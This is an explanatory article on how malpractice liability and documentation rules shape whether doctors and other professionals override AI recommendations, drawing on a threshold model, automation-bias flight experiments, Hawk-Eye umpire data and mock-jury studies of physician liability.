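# How liability and documentation rules affect professionals' willingness to override AI recommendations

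## Overriding an AI recommendation, and the rules that bear on it

AI systems increasingly recommend what doctors, judges and police officers should conclude or do. Most of these professionals remain formally free to reject a recommendation, but their willingness to do so depends partly on the consequences they would personally face. Liability rules affect those consequences by determining who pays when a decision causes harm, and documentation rules affect them by determining what a professional has to write down.

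*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a routine case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor follows the flag, the patient gets care that the doctor thinks is unnecessary and that may be harmful. If the doctor rejects it, the doctor has to document and justify the decision to forgo a biopsy, and may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool is right. The doctor could also ignore the flag and document nothing.

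An override is any decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, whether the doctor justifies it in writing or silently ignores the recommendation. Only the first is a formal dissent, meaning an override that the doctor enters in a record others can read. Silent overrides come naturally to some doctors. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed ten physicians a mock-up of an AI prescribing tool, and one said that if the tool's options are bad, "you do your own thing, and then there's no harm no foul." But a silent override can still leave a record. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) pointed out that software that issues rule-based drug warnings keeps an audit trail of those a physician ignored.

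A liability rule puts professionals at risk of loss if they are wrong. Their liability exposure is the chance that the law will hold them responsible for harm, multiplied by the loss they would suffer as a result. A documentation rule requires them to record a reason for overriding, for following, or for both, which adds work whether or not their choice is right. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes an uneven rule at a hospital in Shenzhen. A physician reviewing a diagnosis proposed by a language model may accept it as it stands, but must record a reason for modifying it. A physician who rejects it must supply their own diagnosis. The system logs every override for audit.

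### Malpractice, and what a written record does in court

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove four things. The first is that the doctor had a duty to care for the patient. This can be disputed, and StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, gives the example of a cardiologist whose only involvement was a phone call. The second is that the doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent physician with similar training would have done. The third is that the breach caused the harm. If a doctor missed an infection but the patient died of a long-standing heart condition, the claim fails. The fourth is that the patient suffered damage that money can compensate. Ridgely and Greenberg describe the standard of care as the care typical of physicians in the locality or, in most US jurisdictions, of the average physician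 nationally, so a doctor can meet it without excelling. Expert witnesses establish the standard in a given case, and the parties may offer clinical guidelines as evidence.

Physicians face legal risk whether they follow an AI recommendation or override it. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, note that a patient suing a physician must show that the decision to follow or depart from the model's prediction was unreasonable. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, one of the cases they discuss, a heart-screening program wrongly returned a normal result for a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The physicians relied on the result, and the patient died within weeks. The court let the claim go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized the output or reached the right answer independently. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation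 or erosion?*, observes that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation faces the accusation of having disregarded information they had. Little case law exists on how courts will weigh these two accusations. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth close study on physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them from outside health care.

Doctors also find it hard to estimate their legal exposure. Most patients who experience a medical error never sue, and according to Ridgely and Greenberg, about 20% of those who do sue win. But a doctor who wins at trial has still lost considerable time and money. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which physicians misjudged their legal risk and changes in the law did little to alter their perception of it. Perceived exposure therefore seems likely to drive behavior more than actual exposure does. Outside medicine,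 exposure can be quite different. US police officers, for instance, often have qualified immunity, which shields individual officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

A written record can protect the person who made it. Candello, a division of the insurer that covers Harvard's medical institutions, analyzed more than 65,000 US malpractice cases closed between 2014 and 2023. Its *National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024) found that 20% of the cases involved at least one documentation failure, and that such failures more than doubled the odds of a payment. A missing rationale was among the failures that raised the odds significantly. Some of this correlation may arise because careless treatment and careless notes go together, but it fits the standard advice in StatPearls that doctors may depart from a protocol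 as long as they always explain the medical reason.

The same record can also help the patient's lawyer. StatPearls mentions multiple cases in which a clinician repeatedly ignored a medication alert and the patient was harmed. Ridgely and Greenberg describe a "Catch-22" in which doctors receive too many warnings to attend to them all, while the system keeps evidence that it gave them. Explaining an override avoids the charge of inattention, but a lawyer can then question the explanation. One physician interviewed by Mansi and Riedl imagined being asked which guidelines a rejection had relied on and how well the doctor knew them. Another felt much more comfortable prescribing after documenting a specialist's opinion. British clinicians were similarly divided in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, where 3 of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not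 following an AI tool and 2 thought such tools would help them document and defend their decisions. These small interview studies, which concern largely hypothetical systems, show that both attitudes exist but provide little evidence of how common each one is.

### A simple model of the choice

A calculation in made-up units can illustrate how these pressures combine. It counts the burden on the professional, which may differ from the harm to the patient.

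Let p be the professional's belief, between 0 and 1, that the AI is wrong. Let Lf be the penalty for wrongly following the recommendation, Lo the penalty for wrongly overriding it, and d the effort of writing a reason for an override. Following has an expected cost of p·Lf. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)·Lo, plus d. A professional who wants to keep their own costs down overrides when

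p·Lf > (1 − p)·Lo + d,

which rearranges to

p > (Lo + d) / (Lf + Lo).

The right-hand side is a threshold: how sure the professional must be that the AI is wrong before overriding it.

| Setting | Lf | Lo | Effort of writing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal penalties, nothing to write | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Heavier penalty for a wrong override | 100 | 150 | 0 | 60% |
| Reason required for overriding | 100 | 100 | 10, on overriding | 55% |
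| Reason required for following | 100 | 100 | 10, on following | 45% |
| Reason required for overriding, and it protects the writer | 100 | 90 | 5, on overriding | 50% |

With equal penalties and no paperwork, the professional backs whichever answer seems more likely. If the penalty for a wrong override rises from 100 to 150, a doctor who is 55% sure the AI is wrong will follow it anyway, because the threshold for overriding rises to 60%. With both penalties at 100, a writing requirement worth 10 units moves the threshold by five points. Requiring written reasons for following the AI lowers the threshold to (Lo − d) / (Lf + Lo), or 90/200 (45%), while requiring them for overriding raises it to 55%. A rule that demanded equally laborious reasons for both choices would leave it at 50%.

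The last row is best compared with the second. If an unexplained wrong override carries a penalty of 150, and a note that takes 5 units of effort reduces the penalty to 90, the threshold falls from 60% to 95/190, or 50%. The documentation rule has then made overriding easier. The threshold would stay at 60% if the note lowered the penalty only to 137.5, so fairly modest legal protection is enough to offset the effort of writing it. If the note instead gave the other side better evidence and raised the penalty to 180, the threshold would rise to about 66%.

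By the same formula, the effort of writing matters most when little is at stake. If the penalty for either mistake is 1,000, a 10-unit note moves the threshold only to 50.5%. If the penalty is 10, the same note moves it to 100%, and the professional would follow even a recommendation they knew to be wrong. If the doctor can choose between an unexplained override (penalty 150, no effort) and an explained one (penalty 90, effort 5), explaining is worthwhile only if the doctor's chance of being wrong exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. A doctor more than 92% sure that the AI is wrong would not bother. So under a voluntary system, the disagreements doctors are most confident about may be the ones that go unrecorded.

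McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop a fuller version of this idea. In their main model, a decision-maker suffers an extra penalty for errors made against the recommendation. In an extension, any departure carries a fixed penalty, which gives the same threshold as the formula above. They show that such decision-makers follow the recommendation too often and fail to use what they privately know about the case, so their decisions can be worse than they would have been without the algorithm. One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. Alex Albright's model of Kentucky bail judges also depends on the consequences judges face for their errors.

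They also argue that the extra penalty is usually heavier for doing less than the tool recommends than for doing more. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against an algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit, while a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may well face one. On this account, the thyroid case is the harder kind of override because the tool recommends the cautious course. The penalty can also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and if they treat the recommendation as their reference point, an error made against it will feel like a loss. Someone who weights losses one and a half times as heavily as gains would behave as if Lo were 150 when it was 100, as in the second row of the table.

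Some real behavior does not fit this model easily. Most of Mansi and Riedl's physicians said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because acting on it might add to their liability. In the model's terms, they feared Lf more than Lo, so liability encouraged them to override. Penalties may also change how accurate the AI is. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which physicians underuse AI at intermediate levels of liability because they worry about being sued, and overuse it at high levels because the developer then has more reason to invest in accuracy. The formula also treats p as fixed, but a doctor who has to write a reason may look at the scan again and change their mind, and how often that happens can't be calculated from the penalties.

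### Override rate, correctness and recorded reasons

The override rate, the share of recommendations that professionals reject, is the easiest thing to measure about any such rule, but it is almost impossible to interpret on its own. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero may reflect uncritical acceptance, often called automation bias, but may equally come from an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may mean only that people are tired of alerts.

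Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat appropriate reliance as a more demanding goal than catching the AI's errors, because it also requires accepting good recommendations.

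An invented example shows how overrides can become less frequent but more often correct. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Doctors override 150, including 80 of the wrong ones. The hospital then requires a written reason for each override, and overrides fall to 80, including 70 of the wrong ones. The override rate almost halves, while the share of overrides that are correct rises from 53% to 88%. Wrong final decisions fall from 90 to 40, assuming each justified override leads to the right answer. But the doctors now miss 30 AI errors instead of 20. If a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, total harm rises from 270 units to 310. Judging the rule therefore requires counting both kinds of error and estimating how much harm each does.

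The quality of the recorded reasons is a third, separate matter. A doctor can be right to override and still click the first reason on a menu, or write a careful defense of a mistaken override. Sánchez reports that the ethicist Daniel Sokol recommends clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected an algorithm's advice, without simply citing the algorithm's output as the reason. Such notes would let a hospital interpret its override rate. In the thyroid case, a useful note would state what the doctor saw on the ultrasound that made a cyst more likely than a cancer, so that a colleague could check it against the image. Picking "clinical judgment" from a list would satisfy many documentation rules but give the colleague nothing to check.

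## Experiments on people who must answer for decisions made with a machine

A doctor who expects to explain a decision may examine the evidence more carefully, or may choose the answer that is easier to defend. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began using simulated flights to test which happens. Their automated aid was a simple program that issued prompts, not an AI system, but participants still had to decide whether to act on a prompt or check it first.

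### The simulated flights

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a task in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned the students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

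Skitka counted two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction instead of overriding it when better evidence contradicts it.

In a study of 80 students that did not vary accountability, those with an automated aid often missed events it failed to announce and often followed its wrong instructions. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 out of 100, against 84 for those without it).

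Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then added accountability to this task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or a specific part of it. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Accountability for narrower measures, such as response time or tracking the target, did not bring the same benefit. People seem to direct their effort to whatever they expect to be questioned about. If so, a hospital that holds radiologists accountable for how fast they read scans should not expect them to catch more of an AI's errors.

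*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who identified enemies in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave working pilots an airline cockpit version of the same problem and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers both students and commercial pilots, reports that participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors with it.

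That last result is only a correlation, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Imposing accountability may have had no effect because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. If so, a new documentation rule may change less for a doctor who already worries about malpractice than the student experiments suggest.

### Answering for the result or for the reasoning

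Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish between holding people accountable for their results and for how they tried to achieve them. In the thyroid case, the doctor would be judged under pure outcome accountability only on whether the nodule turned out to be cancer, and under pure process accountability on whether they examined the scan properly and had good grounds for rejecting the flag, regardless of the diagnosis. Malpractice law mixes the two, since a patient must show both harm and unreasonable conduct.

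The distinction suggests that people who answer for outcomes will weigh the penalty for wrongly following the AI against the penalty for wrongly overriding it, as in the simple model of the choice. People who answer for process have a reason to check the recommendation, because a careful check protects them even if they are wrong. That should make overrides more accurate, but not necessarily more frequent, since checking will often confirm that the AI is right. If an institution treats following the AI as good procedure, process accountability could instead discourage overriding.

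The evidence doesn't show that process accountability, which documentation rules rely on, reliably produces better decisions. The students who improved in the flight experiment were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, which is closer to outcome accountability. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters accountable for their accuracy also outperformed those accountable for their reasoning, although process accountability did more to spread useful knowledge. Tournament forecasters repeatedly learn whether they were right, whereas a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not find out for years.

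A review by Lerner and Tetlock (2003) concluded that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or increase it, depending on the circumstances. One circumstance is whether people know their audience's views. Tetlock's earlier experiments found that people who know these views tend to shift toward them, while people who don't think more carefully. A doctor who must justify an override to a manager known to favor the AI may therefore be less willing to override than one who must justify it to a colleague whose opinion is unknown.

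Professional identity may also matter. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment on business decisions, accountable "creatives" gave market research less weight than those who were not accountable. Accountability also made participants more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. If the same happens with AI, a duty to justify decisions could lead professionals to defend their overrides more firmly without making those overrides correct more often.

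### Tennis umpires and public correction

Tennis umpires provide evidence from professionals at work. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. After a challenge, a stadium screen shows where the ball landed, and the original call is void if Hawk-Eye contradicts it. Umpires therefore know that a machine may publicly prove them wrong, although they make their calls before seeing its result and so are not accepting or overriding a recommendation.

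*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) compared 109 men's matches played without this review and 589 played with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure umpires' errors with and without review. The table gives the errors per 100 calls on balls landing within 100 mm of a line.

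| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calls, without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| Original calls, with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Errors left after successful challenges | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

The umpires' total error rate fell even before any calls were corrected. Adjusted for the difficulty of the calls and the type of match, the fall was 1.1 percentage points, or about 8% of the original error rate, and was not statistically significant. Knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes did not make the umpires noticeably more careless, but it may not have made them more accurate either.

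The mix of errors changed more clearly. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the share that umpires wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed in by a similar margin, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points, though that estimate is imprecise. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the total error rate rose by 7.3 points, or about 23%. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* attributes that increase to umpires' new tendency to call balls in when they were out.

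The rules of tennis may explain why umpires leaned toward calling balls in. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues think umpires were trying to avoid this second dispute.

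Umpires were probably not just trying to minimize how often Hawk-Eye overruled them. Successful challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so an umpire who was completely unsure about a ball could have reduced the chance of a reversal by calling it out. If umpires minded the two mistakes equally before review, and review added only the unpleasantness of being overruled, they would lean toward "in" only if having an "out" call reversed was at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" call reversed (33.8 divided by 21.6). This calculation is rough, and umpires may not have known these rates, but it suggests that the size of a penalty can outweigh its likelihood.

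After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires became more likely to call close balls "in" later in the same match, and after it overturned an "in" call, they became less likely to do so. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was about 9 percentage points stronger per reversal in one version of the analysis.

These results don't isolate the effect of embarrassment. Umpires may also have learned about their own eyesight from Hawk-Eye, because before review they called close balls out more often than in, which fits a known error in how people perceive moving objects. The rise in errors on close serves is harder to explain as learning. Tournaments also did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

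*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied the first season in which Major League Baseball players could ask an automated system to review ball and strike calls. Players made 8,447 challenges, and the system overturned 53.6% of the calls. Umpires who were corrected adjusted later calls near the same edge of the strike zone, but the adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. A single public correction may therefore have only a brief effect. The league also changed its definition of the strike zone that year, so wider changes in umpiring are difficult to attribute to the review system.

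### Visible reliance on AI and felt responsibility

The umpires risked embarrassment for contradicting a machine, but people may also be embarrassed to rely on one. Almog and colleagues cite two 2025 experiments by David Almog. In one, concern about their image led people to disregard AI recommendations even when other people's opinions had no effect on their pay. In the other, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Scrutiny can thus increase overriding while making decisions worse.

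How responsible people feel also depends on what the system lets them do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups in which a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

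Participants with a single available action felt less morally responsible than those in the other groups and felt they had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the two-option and six-option groups. Accuracy improved only in the single-option group, where the AI had in effect made the decision. The results on the AI's responsibility are less clear. Faas and colleagues write in their summary that it did not differ between groups, but they also report a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

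Participants rejected all the actions in under 2% of decisions overall and about 3% in the single-option group. Doing so could not save the drone. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and argue that overseers need both real power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to use it. A hospital could create the same problem by allowing doctors to reject an AI recommendation but giving them no time to reach their own diagnosis. If people check because they feel accountable, as the pilot results suggest, such a system might discourage checking even though the doctor is formally responsible.

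The drone experiment did not vary accountability, and no participant had to justify an override. It also measured how responsible participants felt, whereas mock-jury studies measure how much other people blame the decision-maker.

### How far the results carry over to doctors and police

The students in the flight experiments could check the aid against gauges they knew to be accurate, so once they looked, they could tell whether to override. An endocrinologist may remain unsure about an ultrasound however many times they re-examine it. The student results therefore apply best to cases where the professional has reliable evidence against the AI's recommendation and only needs a reason to look at it. Even in those cases, the students faced an uncomfortable conversation soon afterward, while a doctor faces a small chance of a lawsuit years later. Trials in which clinicians had to write a justification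 that colleagues could see are closer to the students' situation than to the threat of a lawsuit.

Umpires are a better match in some respects because they are experienced professionals whose mistakes have real consequences. But Hawk-Eye's average error is only 3.6 mm, so an umpire can't plausibly argue that the machine was wrong. Almog and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to a less reliable system, whose corrections they can reasonably contest. A doctor may also know things about the patient that the AI does not, while an umpire has almost no private information about where the ball landed.

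The finding most likely to carry over is that professionals shift toward the mistake that causes them less trouble. Almog and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which the less skilled were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case is the worse error. These radiologists made the same kind of trade, though the study involved neither AI nor a new accountability rule. The result also fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that advice to do more, such as a biopsy, is harder to override than advice to do less.

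Such a shift can be harmful even if total errors fall. In the tennis data, ignoring the burden of correcting mistakes, the umpires' change in behavior made review less valuable when a wrong "in" call was more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call. Differences that large are plausible in medicine, where a missed cancer can be far worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

None of these experiments tested police officers. An officer with qualified immunity may have little to fear personally from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, so a supervisor's opinion could matter more. If the supervisor wants an arrest, Tetlock's findings on audiences whose views are known suggest that having to explain the decision to that supervisor would make the officer less likely to reject the AI's match.

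## Doctors given unusual treatment advice: legal doctrine and a mock-jury test

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has to guess how a court would judge the decision. This is hardest when the AI recommends a treatment most doctors would not give, because accepting the advice and rejecting it can both look reckless if the patient is harmed. In 2019, three legal scholars worked out what existing US malpractice law implied for such cases. A later experiment found that potential jurors judged some of them quite differently.

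### Why the law favored using AI only for confirmation

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is correct for the patient, and whether the doctor accepts it. The patient does well if the doctor accepts correct advice or rejects incorrect advice, and is harmed otherwise.

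Suppose a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy. The standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks, the alternative is 4,500 mg, and only one is right for her.

| AI recommends | Is the AI right? | Doctor | Dose given | Outcome | Likely liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg (standard) | Yes | Accepts | 900 mg | Good | No |
| 900 mg (standard) | Yes | Rejects | 4,500 mg | Harm | Yes |
| 900 mg (standard) | No | Accepts | 900 mg | Harm | No |
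| 900 mg (standard) | No | Rejects | 4,500 mg | Good | No |
| 4,500 mg (nonstandard) | Yes | Accepts | 4,500 mg | Good | No |
| 4,500 mg (nonstandard) | Yes | Rejects | 900 mg | Harm | No |
| 4,500 mg (nonstandard) | No | Accepts | 4,500 mg | Harm | Yes |
| 4,500 mg (nonstandard) | No | Rejects | 900 mg | Good | No |

In half of the scenarios the patient is not harmed and so has no grounds to sue. In two of the harmful ones the doctor gives 900 mg, as a competent colleague would, and so meets the standard of care even though the dose turns out to be wrong. Liability is likely only when the patient receives 4,500 mg and is harmed, whether the AI recommended that dose or advised against it.

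A doctor who always gives the standard dose is therefore legally safe whatever the AI recommends. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes a passage in which Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" legal use of medical AI is to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway.

In the simple model of the choice, the effect of liability then depends entirely on what the AI recommends. If it recommends 900 mg, the doctor risks liability only by wrongly overriding it, so the threshold for overriding is 100%. On legal grounds alone, a doctor who was almost certain that the patient needed 4,500 mg would still give 900 mg. If the AI recommends 4,500 mg, the penalties are reversed and the threshold falls to zero, so the slightest doubt justifies rejecting the advice. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make doctors less likely to override conventional advice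 and more likely to override unconventional advice.

Price and colleagues thought this would waste much of AI's value. If the AI correctly recommends 4,500 mg and a cautious doctor gives 900 mg, the patient suffers but the doctor faces no legal consequence. Radiology Business quotes their warning that doctors may reject good advice "in some cases to patients' detriment."

They also predicted, in a passage that HealthExec quotes, that relying on AI would become a defense for nonstandard treatment well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. One reason to expect this order is that US courts often excuse a doctor whose treatment has the support of a respectable minority of the profession. Once such a minority follows AI advice, its members gain a defense. Doctors who stay with the older practice keep theirs until very few colleagues still agree with them.

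### What potential jurors thought

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the four harmful scenarios on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one scenario, in which a doctor reviewed a cancer patient's file. The file routinely included a dose recommendation from Oncology-AI, a system with all the relevant regulatory approvals. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician in similar circumstances could have made that decision. Higher ratings imply a lower risk of liability.

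| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose (900 mg) | 5.77 (patient got 900 mg) | 3.87 (patient got 4,500 mg) |
| Nonstandard dose (4,500 mg) | 5.09 (patient got 4,500 mg) | 4.55 (patient got 900 mg) |

For standard advice, the participants agreed with the legal analysis. They rated accepting it far more reasonable than rejecting it.

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, participants' judgments did not match the legal doctrine. Under the doctrine, a doctor who rejects that advice and gives 900 mg should be safe from liability, and one who follows it should be exposed. Participants instead rated the doctor who gave 4,500 mg as more reasonable, by 5.09 to 4.55. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Tobia and colleagues conclude, fairly cautiously, that doctors do not necessarily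 make themselves safer by rejecting unusual advice.

Under the doctrine, only the dose should have mattered, but these participants gave the AI's advice nearly twice as much weight as the dose. A doctor who gave the standard dose of 900 mg scored 5.77 when the AI supported it and 4.55 when the AI advised against it, a difference of 1.22 points. A doctor who gave 4,500 mg scored 5.09 with the AI's support and 3.87 against its advice, also a difference of 1.22. Giving the standard dose instead of 4,500 mg raised the score by only 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI's advice.

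The same averages could arise if some participants cared only about the AI's recommendation and others only about standard care. Ratings would then form two clusters when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, but Tobia and colleagues found only one cluster in every scenario. When asked directly, 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of an importance scale.

Hindsight may explain part of the AI's influence. Every scenario ended in harm, so the advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Rejecting correct advice may look worse than following incorrect advice. Real jurors would have the same hindsight, though, since patients who do well rarely sue.

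The sample also shrank unevenly. Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 for failing comprehension checks and 11 for other reasons, leaving 1,356. The largest remaining group had 401 people (standard advice accepted) and the smallest had 284 (nonstandard advice rejected). If the groups started out equal, the researchers dropped about 22% of the first and 45% of the second. Many people apparently found it hard to follow a story in which a doctor rejects unusual advice, and real jurors might too. But the exclusions don't seem to have produced the result, because it held when the researchers included everyone.

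Tacconelli (2023), in *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, repeated the experiment with 1,188 US adults, 1,367 German adults and 198 German physicians. In all three groups, accepting standard advice protected the doctor, but accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice made no difference to the risk of liability. The physicians were much more lenient overall, which matters in Germany because professional judges decide malpractice claims there and rely on medical experts. The original result could be read as showing that accepting nonstandard advice is safer than rejecting it, or only that rejecting it offers no protection. The replication better supports the second, weaker reading.

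### From ratings to legal risk

A rating of 4.55 doesn't measure the chance of losing a lawsuit. It is above the midpoint of the scale, and only the doctor who gave 4,500 mg against the AI's advice scored below it. Real jurors also hear opposing experts, receive legal instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Most claims settle before trial, although both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

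If nobody disputes that 900 mg was standard care, a judge can rule for the doctor without a jury hearing the case. A doctor who rejects unusual advice may therefore be safer in court than the mock jurors' ratings suggest, provided the standard is clear. When experts disagree about the standard, the jury's attitude to AI could matter a great deal.

The ratings also cover only cases where harm has already happened, while a doctor choosing a dose must consider how likely each choice is to cause it. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who is extremely confident the advice is wrong may have good reason to reject it despite the legal incentive to follow it. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* turns this into a rule of thumb that physicians should follow AI unless they feel strongly that it is wrong.

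That may overstate the legal incentive. Suppose, for illustration, that juries would find against 30% of doctors who caused harm by following unusual advice and 40% of those who caused harm by overriding it. With equal damages and no paperwork, the threshold for overriding would be 40/70, or about 57%, which is only slightly above 50% but far above the doctrine's threshold of zero. If doctors came to believe that juries think as these participants did, they would become much less willing to reject unusual advice than the 2019 analysis implies.

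*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* (2025) warns that juries may punish doctors after a bad outcome whether they accepted the AI's advice or overruled it. Tobia and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because it had no comparison group in which a doctor decided without AI. It also didn't vary whether the doctor had written down a reason for rejecting the advice, so it doesn't show how much a good explanation would have raised the 4.55.

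In an October 2025 interview with Medical Economics, Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, still considered confirmation the safest use of AI "for now". But she cited the mock-jury results as a sign that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from standard care.

### Whether deferring to better machines will become a duty

The standard of care can change, and if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, courts might start to treat rejecting its advice as negligent. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that US law would push in this direction. They wrote mainly about diagnosis but expected the same reasoning to extend to treatment.

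The legal argument begins with the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that sailed in 1928 without a working radio and so missed storm warnings. An appeals court held in 1932 that this was negligent, even though tugboats did not yet generally carry radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case he proposed weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it was expected to prevent. That test would easily justify using an accurate and inexpensive diagnostic AI.

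Doctors long had more protection than tugboat owners because they could defend themselves by showing that they had followed professional custom. Froomkin and colleagues show that this defense has weakened. By 2009 almost half of US states judged doctors by what was reasonable rather than by what most doctors did. In 1974 Washington's highest court found an eye doctor negligent for omitting a cheap glaucoma test that the profession did not routinely give to patients under 40, although no other court directly followed that decision.

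New technology can also enter the standard of care quickly. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used x-rays only as a matter of extreme care. It declined to treat the failure to take one as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court had accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could support a negligence claim. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to meet less resistance than most medical inventions, because a clinic can send its images to a remote computer without buying expensive equipment.

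Froomkin and colleagues argue that once the machine is significantly more likely to be right, a doctor who overrides it takes a "terrible malpractice risk." They consider this dangerous because doctors who always defer could lose their skills, and future systems would have fewer independent human diagnoses to learn from. If every patient with certain symptoms received the treatment the AI recommended, nobody might discover that another treatment worked better. Courts may also be slow to abandon a technology that disappoints. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labor and some brain injuries. Later studies cast doubt on this, but malpractice verdicts based on the technology continued. Froomkin and colleagues therefore want the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor.

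Their historical examples support a duty to use a good tool more strongly than a duty to obey it. The x-ray cases concerned doctors who failed to take an x-ray, not doctors who took one and disagreed with what it seemed to show. An AI's better average accuracy also does not establish that it is right in a particular disagreement. Suppose an AI alone would diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and a doctor alone would diagnose 800. If the doctor overrides the AI in only 20 cases, and is right in 15 of them while the AI is right in the other 5, the total rises to 910, even though the doctor is less accurate overall.

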